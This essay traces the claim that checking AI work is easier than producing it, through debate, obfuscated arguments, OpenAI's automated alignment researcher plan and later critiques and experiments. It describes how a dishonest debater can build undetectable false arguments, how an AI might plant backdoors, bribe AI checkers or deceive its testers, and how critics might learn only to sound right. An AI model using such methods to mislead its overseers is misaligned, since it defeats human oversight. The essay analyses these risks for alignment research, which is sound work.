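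Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice. The proof for Bob's test is fairly short, so he could persuade the judge that Alice would have found a mistake if there were one. Nobody, however, should expect him to find the factors. They worried that the two kinds of argument are harder to tell apart in other subjects, and mentioned mathematical proofs that experts wrongly accepted for years.

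### A recipe for obfuscated arguments

They also describe how a debater can construct such an argument without cryptography. Alice looks for a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should be one an honest debater might make, and substantial enough to support her answer if the judge accepts it. She then argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, supporting each of these statements in the same way, and so on. She ends up either defending true claims or collecting false ones that the judge lets her assume.

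In formal logic, the recipe can be carried out exactly. Write $B \Rightarrow G$ for "$B$ implies $G$", which is false only when $B$ is true and $G$ is false. To defend a false statement $G$, Alice picks some statement $B$ that is as likely to be true as false and asserts

$$B \Rightarrow G \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow G) \Rightarrow G.$$

Together these imply $G$, so one of them must be false. If $B$ is true, only the left statement is false, and if $B$ is false, only the right one is false. A debater who doesn't know whether $B$ is true cannot tell which statement to attack.

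Alice can now split each statement again with a new choice of $B$. A true statement splits into two true ones, and the false statement splits into one true and one false. After 20 rounds, there are 1,048,576 statements, and exactly one of them is false. Bob can reach it only by guessing right 20 times in a row.

Barnes and Christiano thought that for every physics question they had been studying, they could build dishonest arguments that the judge could not distinguish from honest ones. Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown this in experiments. They had built some of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a debater could become good at making them with practice. She said she might notice a suspicious argument in mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge would often be in that position.

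### Why efficient debaters reach only MA

Debate relies on the judge inferring that an argument has no flaw when Bob fails to find one. Obfuscated arguments undermine this inference. It is reasonable if Bob has unlimited computing power, but otherwise the judge can draw it only if Bob would have found any flaw with the computing power he has.

Barnes and Christiano describe two cases in which it would. The argument may be short enough for the debaters to go through all of it, or it may be robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. For example, if the conclusion fails only when at least one step in a hundred is wrong, 500 randomly chosen steps from an argument with a false conclusion will include a faulty one more than 99% of the time.

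Debaters that run in polynomial time can write out only polynomially many steps. If those steps make up the whole argument, a polynomial-time checker with random numbers can verify it. The problems whose answers can be verified this way form the class MA. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, in the complexity analogy, we can trust only conclusions in MA when the debaters have this time limit. MA doesn't restrict how long it took to find the argument, so a model might have learned it during much longer training.

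A reader asked whether each debater could write a complete argument at the start and let the opponent quote from it. This works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it is also limited to MA. Competition between the debaters then adds little. Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computing power to check that many steps, the debaters could just hand over their full arguments. A model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

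Barnes and Christiano found no rule that separates obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but they did not prove that no such rule exists, so the conclusion may not hold for every form of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is one of several later attempts to find such a rule.

### What was left of the hope of 2018

The theorem of Irving and colleagues remains correct because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate reaches only MA, which is slightly beyond NP, instead of PSPACE. The extension to NEXP does not avoid this limit, since it requires debaters with even more computing power.

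Nobody had expected real models to have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano explain that they had hoped only that a model might learn ways to represent a problem that let it find answers quickly, even when an explanation in human terms would be exponentially long. Two such models could then unpack just the part of the explanation they disagreed about. Barnes and Christiano came to see this as too optimistic, because a model's shortcuts might not help it find a flaw in an argument built from human concepts. An expert can be rightly 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

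They also distinguish knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained from patterns in data. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the debaters could dispute how well the rule worked on half of the training data, then on a quarter, and so on. But as Barnes told Filan, an efficient model will not remember how well the rule did on each example. She and Christiano concluded that developers would need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or some other way to trust what models learn from data.

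Irving and others had noted years earlier that optimal play can be too hard for limited debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language and on ordinary questions. This is direct evidence against the 2018 paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It also shows a gap in the checking claim, because a judge may find each step of an argument easy to check and still be unable to tell whether the whole is sound.

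### The same problem in amplification

Barnes and Christiano believed that obfuscated arguments could also be an important limitation for iterated amplification, although it has no dishonest debater. In amplification, the equivalent is splitting a question into subquestions the model can't answer. In the discussion of their post, they explain that we cannot always distinguish a tree that splits a question badly and gets a wrong answer from one that splits it well and gets the right answer unless we unpack the entire tree.

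Suppose $H$ wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks one copy of $X$ whether it has a factor in the lower part of the range, and another copy whether it has one in the upper part. Each copy splits its range further. At the bottom, almost every small range contains no factor, so a model that always answers "no" is almost always right. $H$ combines two answers of "no" and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. This step is valid given the two answers, and a spot check of the subanswers would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

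## 2022 to 2024: The claim becomes a case for automating alignment research

Jan Leike, who had made the checking claim a numbered assumption in 2018, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021. In 2022 he proposed applying the claim to alignment research. He argued that people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem, which may be beyond them. They could instead build an AI system that does alignment research and is aligned well enough to be useful, and this system could then help align its successors. He called such a system a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

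OpenAI adopted the idea in August 2022. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu predict that human researchers will spend more and more time reviewing research by AI systems and less doing their own. Leike published his fullest defence of the claim that December, in the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), and repeated it two months later in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023).

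In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team had four years to work out how to align systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023), sets the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It doesn't make the checking claim, but Leike relied on the claim when he explained the plan that summer to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, and to Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Leopold Aschenbrenner, listed in the announcement as a contributor, used the claim in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Leike, by then at Anthropic, also used it that year in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024).

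### The argument as premises

The case for the plan has four parts:

1. AI systems produce alignment research, and much more of it than people could.
2. People, with help from other AI systems, evaluate this research and use only what passes.
3. Evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it.
4. A limited amount of human labour is therefore enough to oversee a large amount of research.

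Premise 3, the checking claim, is about effort. It supports the conclusion about labour, but how strongly depends on the numbers. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours and that its reviews take about 12 hours in total. At that rate, someone who stopped writing papers could review about 80 in the time it takes to write one. But Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the work, which would multiply research output by 100 or 1,000. Unaided reviewers would fall behind, so AI assistants would have to do most of the evaluation.

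Premise 2 also requires evaluation to be reliable, and evaluation can be easier than generation without being reliable. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. Reviewers accept all 10, along with about 50 (5%) of the unsound ones. They judge 95% of the proposals correctly, perhaps with very little effort, but five out of six proposals they accept are unsound.

In an online discussion of his first proposal, Leike wrote that reviewers can reject many good proposals, because more computing power will produce others, but they must not accept bad ones. He distinguished two versions of the checking claim. In the strong version, people never mistake a bad alignment proposal for a good one, so ordinary training on human feedback would be enough to build the automated researcher. He thought this version was probably false, though it might hold for the first systems that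 can do useful alignment research. In the weaker version, people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was fairly optimistic that this would be enough, but the weaker version could be true even if people with AI help were poor at both.

### From an assumption to a principle

| Source | Wording | Tasks | Use of complexity theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior" | Many tasks, as an assumption | Analogy, labelled as one |
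| Leike, early 2022 | "often easier than generation" | Alignment ideas, as one example | None |
| OpenAI, August 2022 | "substantially easier than producing it" | Alignment research | None |
| *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, December 2022 | "a very general property that holds across many domains" | Formal problems, games, products, jobs, research | Theorem for NP-complete problems if P ≠ NP, analogy for the rest |
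| Leike, February 2023 | "a really general principle that holds across many, many domains" | Later narrowed to academic research | Slogan with NP as an example, then an analogy |
| Filan, July 2023 | "fundamentally easier to evaluate alignment research than it is to do it" | Alignment research | Analogy, not labelled |
| Wiblin, summer 2023 | "easier than generation for a lot of tasks that we care about" | Many tasks, including alignment research | Analogy, not labelled |
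| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | "Evaluation is easier than generation" | AI outputs, research papers | None |
| Leike, July 2024 | "easier than generation, in particular for alignment research" | Alignment research | None |

The wording of the claim grew more confident after 2018, but hardly any of the evidence for it was about alignment research. In August 2022 OpenAI introduced the claim with "We believe" and gave no reason for it. OpenAI did cite evidence that AI help improves evaluation, since people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. The claim names a specific task, but complexity theory cannot support it because nobody has defined alignment research as a formal problem.

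Leike was more careful about what followed from the claim. He told Filan that alignment research could be easier to evaluate than to do without being easy to evaluate. The December essay argues by analogy from its examples to alignment research. It acknowledges that the examples do not imply that the principle holds there, although they are "gesturing very heavily" in that direction.

### What the examples show

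*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* starts with formal problems. Leike writes that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, the claim is formally true for a large class of problems. This is correct for NP-complete problems in the worst case. He adds that the claim has also held in practice for the algorithms people have thought of, and lists SAT solving (finding values that make a logical formula true), graph algorithms, proof search and model checking. Model checking, which asks whether a system can ever violate its specification, fits only partly, because there is no obvious short proof that no violation exists. Reviewers of alignment research mostly need to establish this kind of claim, that a problem is absent.

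The everyday examples come from sport, shopping and employment. People watch a sport only if they can tell who is winning and it is hard to play well. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. A company has to be able to judge its staff with much less work than their jobs take. Otherwise its promotions and firings would be random, and rivals that skipped evaluation would do better.

People keep doing all of these activities partly because someone can judge the results, so the examples are poor evidence of how common such tasks are. Alignment research was not selected this way, because people need it whether or not they can judge it. Leike mentions nutritional supplements as a product for which the claim fails. Testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment that buyers don't have, and he notes that supplements often lack the ingredients or benefits their makers advertise.

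Academic research is the closest comparison. Leike cites an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. He calls this an incredibly high rate, given how little time reviewing takes. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time. If each accepts a quarter and they disagree on 23%, each rejects 46% of the papers the other accepts. The reviews do contain information, as Leike says, but a developer could not rely on them to keep out unsound research.

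Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, where success means that the reviewers accept the paper. He told Wiblin that peer review has sometimes missed fake research for decades, and that people aren't very good at evaluating research unless they have a lot of time.

Aschenbrenner's version relies on the same comparison. He says a paper takes him months or years to write, but he can tell in a couple of hours whether someone else's is any good, though catching fraud might take longer. A reader can dismiss a muddled paper in minutes, but finding the error in a well-written one may mean repeating the work. An AI system trained to please reviewers would stop writing muddled papers first, leaving reviewers to find the errors in well-written ones.

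Aschenbrenner wanted teams of experts to spend a lot of time on every training example. He expected them to catch much misbehaviour even from systems somewhat smarter than themselves, but thought this would work only up to a point. He noted that GPT-2 or even GPT-3 could not reliably detect a misbehaving GPT-4.

### Cryptography and hidden flaws

In his February 2023 talk, Leike had just called the claim a general principle when a listener interrupted him. Leike agreed that the claim has exceptions, including obvious ones in cryptography. Encrypting something is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. The December essay gives the example of an encrypted picture of a dog, which is easy to make but very hard to recognize from the encrypted data.

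An audience member then gave digital signatures as an example in the other direction, since anyone can verify a signature but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. The picture of the dog is also easy to check for anyone who has the key. Whether checking is easier therefore depends on the task and on the evidence that comes with the output, and a supervisor may have to get that evidence from the system she supervises.

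Leike replied that what matters is whether the claim fails for something "we're interested in", and that it holds for academic research, including alignment research. Research is a reasonable place to defend the claim, but P ≠ NP doesn't support the claim there, so the defence depends on evidence such as the NeurIPS experiment.

Cryptography matters to the plan because the AI system doing the research might be hiding something. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* warns that outputs designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than others. For example, programs that play Go better than any human still lose to some simple tricks. An AI system could also plant a backdoor in another model only by controlling the random numbers used in that model's training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would approve the training code.

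Reviewers can't always test such code by running it, because it might do damage immediately. Leike suggests that rewriting the program from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He refers to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. But the theorem covers all possible programs, and a commenter on the essay observed that developers can insist on programs written so that someone can check them.

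Leike's example of research that meets this standard is an AI system that proves mathematical theorems in a formal language. A simple program can check each proof and will reject a wrong one, however capable the system that wrote it. A theorem supports the checking claim here, because deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of limited length is a problem in NP. Such a system could help with mathematical work on alignment and find security holes in software. People would still have to decide whether a proved theorem describes the AI system they are worried about, because a proof checker cannot determine this.

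### Levels of evaluation

The February talk also contains the most detailed use of complexity theory in these years. Leike sorts tasks into levels by how much help people would need from recursive reward modeling to evaluate them. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with an assistant trained on level-one tasks, and so on. Writing a large program is a level-two task if an assistant can point out the program's bugs and people can confirm them.

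For alignment research, level two contains the proposals without any flaw that people would recognize once somebody pointed it out. Level three contains the proposals that survive every refutation, where a refutation fails if it has a flaw that people can recognize. If $x$ is a proposal, $y$ a refutation and $z$ a flaw in the refutation, then $x$ is in level three when

$$\forall y\, \exists z\, \varphi(x,y,z),$$

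where $\varphi$ means that people confirm $z$. Searching for such an $x$ puts "there is" in front, and each new level adds another quantifier, as in the polynomial hierarchy.

Leike offered this as an analogy and described where it breaks down. Level two depends on an assistant that finds every bug. Supervisors also have to know which level a task belongs to, and he didn't know how they would find out. An AI system might be better than they are at identifying the level. If it recognized a level-four task while people were supervising it with level-three methods, their supervision wouldn't limit what it could do.

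A listener asked about IP = PSPACE, the theorem on interactive proofs. Another audience member replied that it was hard to say whether the analogy was useful, and that they had tried and failed to find an equivalent in AI supervision of the proof's use of polynomials. Leike did not claim that the theorem supported his plan.

### Leike's reply to obfuscated arguments

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* treats the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described as exceptions to the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike considers the claim less important for amplification than for recursive reward modeling. He concedes that recursive reward modeling would not work well where evaluation isn't easier, so he needs the claim to hold for alignment research.

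Leike thinks supervisors could handle the prime number example, because someone can explain to them why the standard test is reliable. The harder case is a model with a dependable intuition that it cannot justify. Suppose a model writes a program that works only if a certain number is prime, but gives no evidence that it is. An assistant points out the gap, and people reject the program, whether the intuition was right or the model was trying to sneak in a bug. They may then have to use a slower program or do the job themselves. Leike argues that this matters less for an automated researcher than for a commercial product, because the researcher doesn't have to compete in a market.

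This policy protects against missing evidence, but an obfuscated argument has no such gap for the assistant to point out. If people reject every long argument to be safe, the plan may add little to what they could do alone.

Leike also discusses a model that predicts biological processes accurately but can't explain them. It designs a drug, and even people with an equally capable assistant can't tell whether the drug is safe without giving it to patients. Trials would miss side effects that take many years to appear. He accepts that recursive reward modeling would not work well here unless the safety margins were large enough to learn from real outcomes. He thinks it is unclear how often such cases would arise.

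### Critics that only sound right

The plan depends on assistants that report the flaws they can detect. Leike's team tested this by training a model to tell flawed answers from sound ones, then comparing how often it succeeded with how often its written critiques mentioned the flaw. A large difference would mean that the model could detect flaws it left out of its critiques. According to the December essay, the difference was surprisingly small for summaries, but it did not shrink in larger models, which worried Leike.

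Filan objected that the process might train models toward the wrong goal. People might accidentally train a critic to write critiques that sound good, then use it to train another critic whose critiques sound even better. The model that sorts answers might likewise learn what looks like a problem to people. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the main things to find out. He proposed training a deceptive model to see whether the assisted evaluators catch it. He also proposed having AI systems insert flaws into answers so that the experimenters know which version is worse.

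Filan pointed out that someone still has to judge whether the altered version is worse. Leike answered that the judge can look at why it is worse, which is easier to verify, but he withdrew the term "ground truth" for such labels. Filan then suggested that it might be harder for an AI system to convince people that a good answer is bad than that a bad answer is good. If so, the method has a firmer basis than the general checking claim, because it only needs people to recognize damage. But the method measures how well people find flaws that somebody inserted, which may differ from the flaws a system would choose to deceive them.

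### How many persuasive proposals are wrong

A commenter on Leike's first proposal tried to quantify the problem. Suppose that of the $2^{10000}$ strings of 10,000 bits, $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and $2^{100}$ of these are correct. An AI system that picks at random from the promising ones has a one in $2^{100}$ chance of picking a correct one, and selecting further for looking promising does not improve those odds.

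Giving reviewers more time helps but may not solve the problem. The commenter guessed that $2^{300}$ proposals would pass a quick check during training, $2^{250}$ would convince an expert who had a day, and $2^{150}$ would convince one who had five years. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a reviewer could reject almost every proposal and still let a huge number through.

One critic replied that the argument proves too much. It applies equally to a person who sets out to write something that looks like good alignment work, and its conclusion stays the same however good the reviewers are, until they are nearly perfect. The critic agreed that fooling reviewers is easier than doing good work when evaluations are short, but argued that doing good work rapidly becomes easier when evaluations are long and informed opponents point out holes. Defenders of the argument answered that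 human researchers can examine their own reasoning and show it to others, and that faking a whole chain of reasoning would be easier for an AI system than for a person.

The counting argument depends on training selecting more or less at random among persuasive proposals, which might not be true for a model that learned to reason from honest human work. Approval alone still cannot separate sound proposals from merely persuasive ones, so the plan needs something else that favors sound ones. OpenAI partly planned for this by adding checks that do not rely on judging the research, such as searching a model's internal workings for signs of trouble.

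### If nobody can evaluate alignment research

One of Leike's arguments for the claim didn't depend on examples. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find the solution independently. This would be as much a problem for human research as for automated research.

Commenters gave two answers. The first was that a human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has optimized it to look safe while being unsafe. Readers rely partly on the author's good faith, which they can't do when the author is an AI system whose motives are in question. The second was that people are convinced too easily. The commenter who said this estimated that cryptographers had put about ten times as much effort into learning to recognize good encryption methods as into designing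 AES, a widely used one, and they still can't prove that AES is secure.

An opponent replied that recognizing a good encryption method is still easier than inventing one. The two were counting different kinds of effort. Once a field has learned how to judge its products, each judgement may be easy, but the total should include the effort of learning. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* similarly argues that OpenAI's claim might be true but that evaluating alignment research is currently difficult. Leike told Filan that the lack of consensus shows the problem is hard and the field immature.

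Leike was least confident about philosophy. In a reply listed in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy and that he wasn't sure it is always easier than generation. If alignment needs philosophical progress, then by his own account premise 3 may not hold for that part.

His team also ran an experiment that bears directly on the claim. They trained a model to find bugs in programs and gave its critiques to people who had to judge whether a program worked without running it. In the 2024 talk, Leike reported that the model alone found more of the deliberately inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. People with its help were slightly more accurate on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

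## 2022 to 2026: Does the claim hold for the tasks that matter?

Most of Leike's examples were activities whose results people already know how to judge. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in late 2022 that such examples are a poor guide to other activities. His essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* was part of a dispute with Christiano from 2022 to 2024. Over the same years, several teams compared how well language models check answers with how well they produce them.

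### A program that halts

NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so Wentworth chose a counterexample outside it: writing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints one word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Suppose a program $H$ could always decide correctly whether a program halts on a given input. We could then write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program and uses $H$ to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. $D$ loops forever if $H$ answers "halts", and halts if $H$ answers "loops". If we run $D$ on its own text, it does the opposite of what $H$ answers, so $H$ is wrong about $D$ and therefore cannot exist.

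The comparison gives the checker a much harder job than the writer, because the writer can pick one simple program while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. A checker who saw only simple programs could use a simple rule, such as accepting any program that has no loops and never calls itself. One commenter on the essay generalized this and argued that if an easy procedure produces the answers, the checker can run the same procedure and see whether it produces the answer she was given.

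This trick fails when the producer makes random choices and keeps them secret. Someone can quickly pick two random 300-digit primes and multiply them. As far as anyone knows, a checker who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. But if the producer also hands over the primes, the checker can multiply them and test that each is prime. The primes serve as a witness, which a supervisor can demand as part of the task. This works if the producer has a witness that the supervisor can follow.

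### Sending the work back

Christiano replied that someone who delegates a task doesn't have to accept borderline cases. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it with precise instruments. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can tell the programmer to try again.

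This answers the halting example well, because many programs obviously halt. It works less well when the good outputs are hard to check. Making a pile of sand taller takes almost no effort, but there may be no simple version of a sound plan for aligning a very capable system. The checker also has to know when she can't tell, because she will send back a program that puzzles her but not one that misleads her with a trick. Christiano acknowledged that such tricks are possible, but expected that someone could point out the mistake to him.

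Another commenter objected that a supervisor only has to judge particular outputs. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't imply that any given program is hard to judge. The commenter concluded that the example matters for AI only if some particular dangerous output is easier for an AI to produce than for people to check.

That reading of the theorem is correct, but in training a supervisor scores thousands of outputs, and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. The scoring method therefore has to stay reliable on outputs that training has selected for scoring well. Wentworth thought the real lesson of his example was that checking gets hard when there is an adversary, even an implicit one, because the checker must then be right about every input the adversary might choose.

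### Flaws that someone else points out

Christiano thought that most people believe the checking claim because of everyday experience, not complexity theory. They see that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth answered that people mostly delegate tasks that are easy to check, so those tasks dominate their experience. He added that reviewing seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if errors carried the same penalty.

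Christiano also argued that delegation to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a model in training gains 1 point when a flawed output passes review and loses 5 when reviewers catch the flaw. If they catch 20% of flaws, a flawed output scores an average of $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.2$ points, so training discourages flaws. But a 20% chance of detection would be poor protection against a plan that could do irreparable damage the first time someone used it.

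Both men accepted that it is hard to confirm that a program has no security holes. Christiano said this is because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. He proposed applying the checking claim a second time, as Leike did with bugs, by having an AI system point out a possible flaw and a person confirm it. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

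Wentworth said that he would not expect to notice such examples even if they were common, because they would be hard to confirm. As indirect evidence, he mentioned the unreliability of juries, which suggested to him that jurors can fail to recognize when a lawyer has correctly explained what is wrong with the other side's case. Juries may be unreliable for other reasons, though.

Christiano answered that one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten hours, or a hundred. One can also look in fields where somebody can settle whether a flaw is real. For example, if Alice claims a program is vulnerable and Christiano can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the program. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking C programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

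Christiano had the better evidence on confirming flaws in software. But someone still has to find the flaws, and neither debater can do that in the obfuscated arguments he and Barnes had described. Another commenter pointed out that a program may still be unsafe after an AI system stops reporting flaws in it.

### Plans whose effects nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky had made a broader objection in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. It concerned pivotal acts, his term for actions drastic enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He argues that an AI system able to plan such an act would use facts about the world that people don't know, so people could not work out from their own knowledge where the plan leads. He concludes that no such output is "humanly checkable". If people could foresee every effect of a system's actions,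 he argues, the system would be much weaker than they are in that domain.

Yudkowsky's analogy is an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they have never heard of, but they could switch it on and feel the cold air. Testing lets people check what something does without understanding how it works, as long as a failed test does limited damage. Yudkowsky is concerned with plans whose failure would be fatal, and he adds that a system aware of its situation could choose its visible behaviour to deceive its testers.

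The argument is too strong if it means that people can never check what they could not have worked out themselves. A simple program can check a formal proof, so people can rely on a proof they could never have found. But such a proof establishes a mathematical statement, not what a plan would do in the world.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a second AI system could do the checking. The AI that produced the design could bribe the checker, for example with a design that secretly gives both of them a share of the universe. The objection applies to any scheme in which an AI assistant finds flaws and people confirm them, since a bribe would remove the assistant's reason to report them.

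Christiano responded two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought it was misguided to look for a single pivotal act, because AI systems could reduce the risk gradually, partly by contributing to alignment research. He also wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The two were partly arguing about different outputs. Reviewing many modest research results, as Christiano envisaged, is a more familiar job than approving one decisive plan.

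When a reader asked for examples, Christiano named papers in computer science, theories in physics, software and computer chips. He thought the claim also seemed obviously true of philosophy and alignment ideas, but admitted that the evidence there was less objective. He attached conditions to several of his examples. He said software is easier to judge than to write if the judge can run it, get clear explanations and see good tests, and that machine learning papers often don't contain enough data to judge them. These conditions are more informative than the phrase "virtually every domain" because they show what a supervisor would need.

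### What buyers don't know to check

Wentworth answered that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and that this takes expertise. A customer who can't program can see whether a program works, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could understand or change it.

He developed the point two years later in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He claimed that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle, flip-flops or refrigerator, he would find a flaw that made his life worse and was worth paying to fix. Because he doesn't notice these flaws, they don't affect what he buys, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. For example, when a screen is at the wrong height, people tilt their heads without noticing, and when their necks hurt later, it takes some investigation to find out why.

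Wentworth expects alignment research by AI systems to have defects of this kind, because the people who commission it don't know what to pay attention to. He thinks HCH, Christiano's tree of human copies, would make this worse by adding recursion to the usual difficulties of delegation. He still gives delegated alignment research a significant chance of success, but doesn't expect it to usually work.

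Several readers thought that Wentworth was asking too much, since someone who can't make a chair can still tell whether it holds her weight and has a backrest. Wentworth agreed that every product has some properties that are easy to check, and that it is easy to buy products with those properties. But he claimed that people also care about some properties that aren't easy to check.

Shah objected that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. Hidden defects in a refrigerator are evidence against "verification is easy", but to refute "verification is easier than generation", Wentworth would have to show that building a better refrigerator from scratch is easier than noticing the defects. Shah is right about the logic, but a plan that relies on people to keep out unsound research requires them to notice its defects, no matter how hard it would be to do the research themselves.

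Shah argued that his case for delegation doesn't depend on checking being easy. Suppose AI systems twice as smart as people exist, and the next generation will be four times as smart. If the current systems are aligned, their help improves the odds for the next generation. If they aren't, people have already failed, and more research by people alone is unlikely to change much. This is a reasonable argument for accepting help, but people would still have to check something to find out whether the current systems are aligned.

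Neither side had systematic evidence on whether hidden defects dominate. Wentworth said that his view was very testable but that testing it would take a lot of work, since someone would have to research many different products in depth. One commenter reported the opposite experience, in which learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features they would not have thought of. The answer also depends on the standard for a defect, because with enough effort anyone could find a way to improve almost any product.

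### Tasks outside every complexity class

A reader of Wentworth's 2024 essay asked whether advanced AI would be solving problems outside NP. Wentworth replied that most real problems are. For example, he said he could not write down a formula specifying which refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct.

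In another of his examples, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty. When the product fails, a worker can't tell whether their own part was faulty. The checker here lacks information, so more computing power would not help.

Another commenter pointed out that "problem" has two meanings, one formal and one informal. Some formal problems, such as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, are probably outside NP, but it is easy to describe a slow method of solving them. Nobody can describe any method that takes a list of refrigerators and returns the best one for Wentworth's long-term values. If he had a quick way to score each refrigerator, the problem would be in P, because a computer could score them all and pick the highest. Like alignment research, choosing a refrigerator has no complexity class until someone defines the task formally, so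 P ≠ NP doesn't support the checking claim for such tasks, and the halting problem doesn't refute it.

Machine learning papers still appeal to P ≠ NP. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking an answer is easier for a language model than producing one, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that language models are "aligned with majority people". What most people believe about worst-case running times is not evidence of how a model performs on ordinary questions, so only measurements could support the assumption.

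### Answering, judging and criticizing

In one of the earliest careful comparisons, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained the same models to answer questions, judge whether an answer has a flaw, and describe the flaw in words. To put the three abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers, then measured the quality of one picked at random, the one the model judged better, and the one that fared better under the model's own critiques. A person first decided which critiques were valid, or a program did so on the artificial tasks.

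The tasks were summarizing one aspect of a text, adding two six-digit numbers, finding values that satisfy a 3-SAT formula, putting words in alphabetical order and answering questions about a passage. Choosing between two answers, by judgement or by critique, consistently gave better results than picking at random, except where a model could not do the task at all. Models could therefore sometimes recognize their own bad answers.

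However, the models' skill at judging answers did not match their skill at criticizing them. Their judgements were more useful than their critiques on summaries and 3-SAT, but less useful on addition and reading questions. The 3-SAT result is striking because a single unsatisfied clause is easy to check and proves the answer wrong, yet the models could often tell that an answer was wrong without naming such a clause.

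Saunders and colleagues chose the four artificial tasks partly because critiques of answers are easier to evaluate than the answers themselves, so these results do not show how common such tasks are. Summaries are a more realistic test. Readers found no flaw in more than 30% of the strongest models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Larger models' flawed summaries were harder to criticize, but the models' ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster than the difficulty grew. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend is fundamental.

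They compare their expectation to the proven fact that P is contained in NP. This is more careful than appealing to P ≠ NP, but it doesn't imply that checking is ever easier. They also list as a limitation that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For example, evaluating a proposal for solving climate change might require answers to complex economic questions, which could in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

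### Recognizing and recalling facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three gaps that researchers often treat as one. A model may recognize a fact it can't recall, check a solution it can't find, or prefer writing it can't match. They connect only the second gap to P versus NP. Much of the evidence that models check better than they produce may therefore have nothing to do with complexity theory.

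To study facts, they invented 150, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

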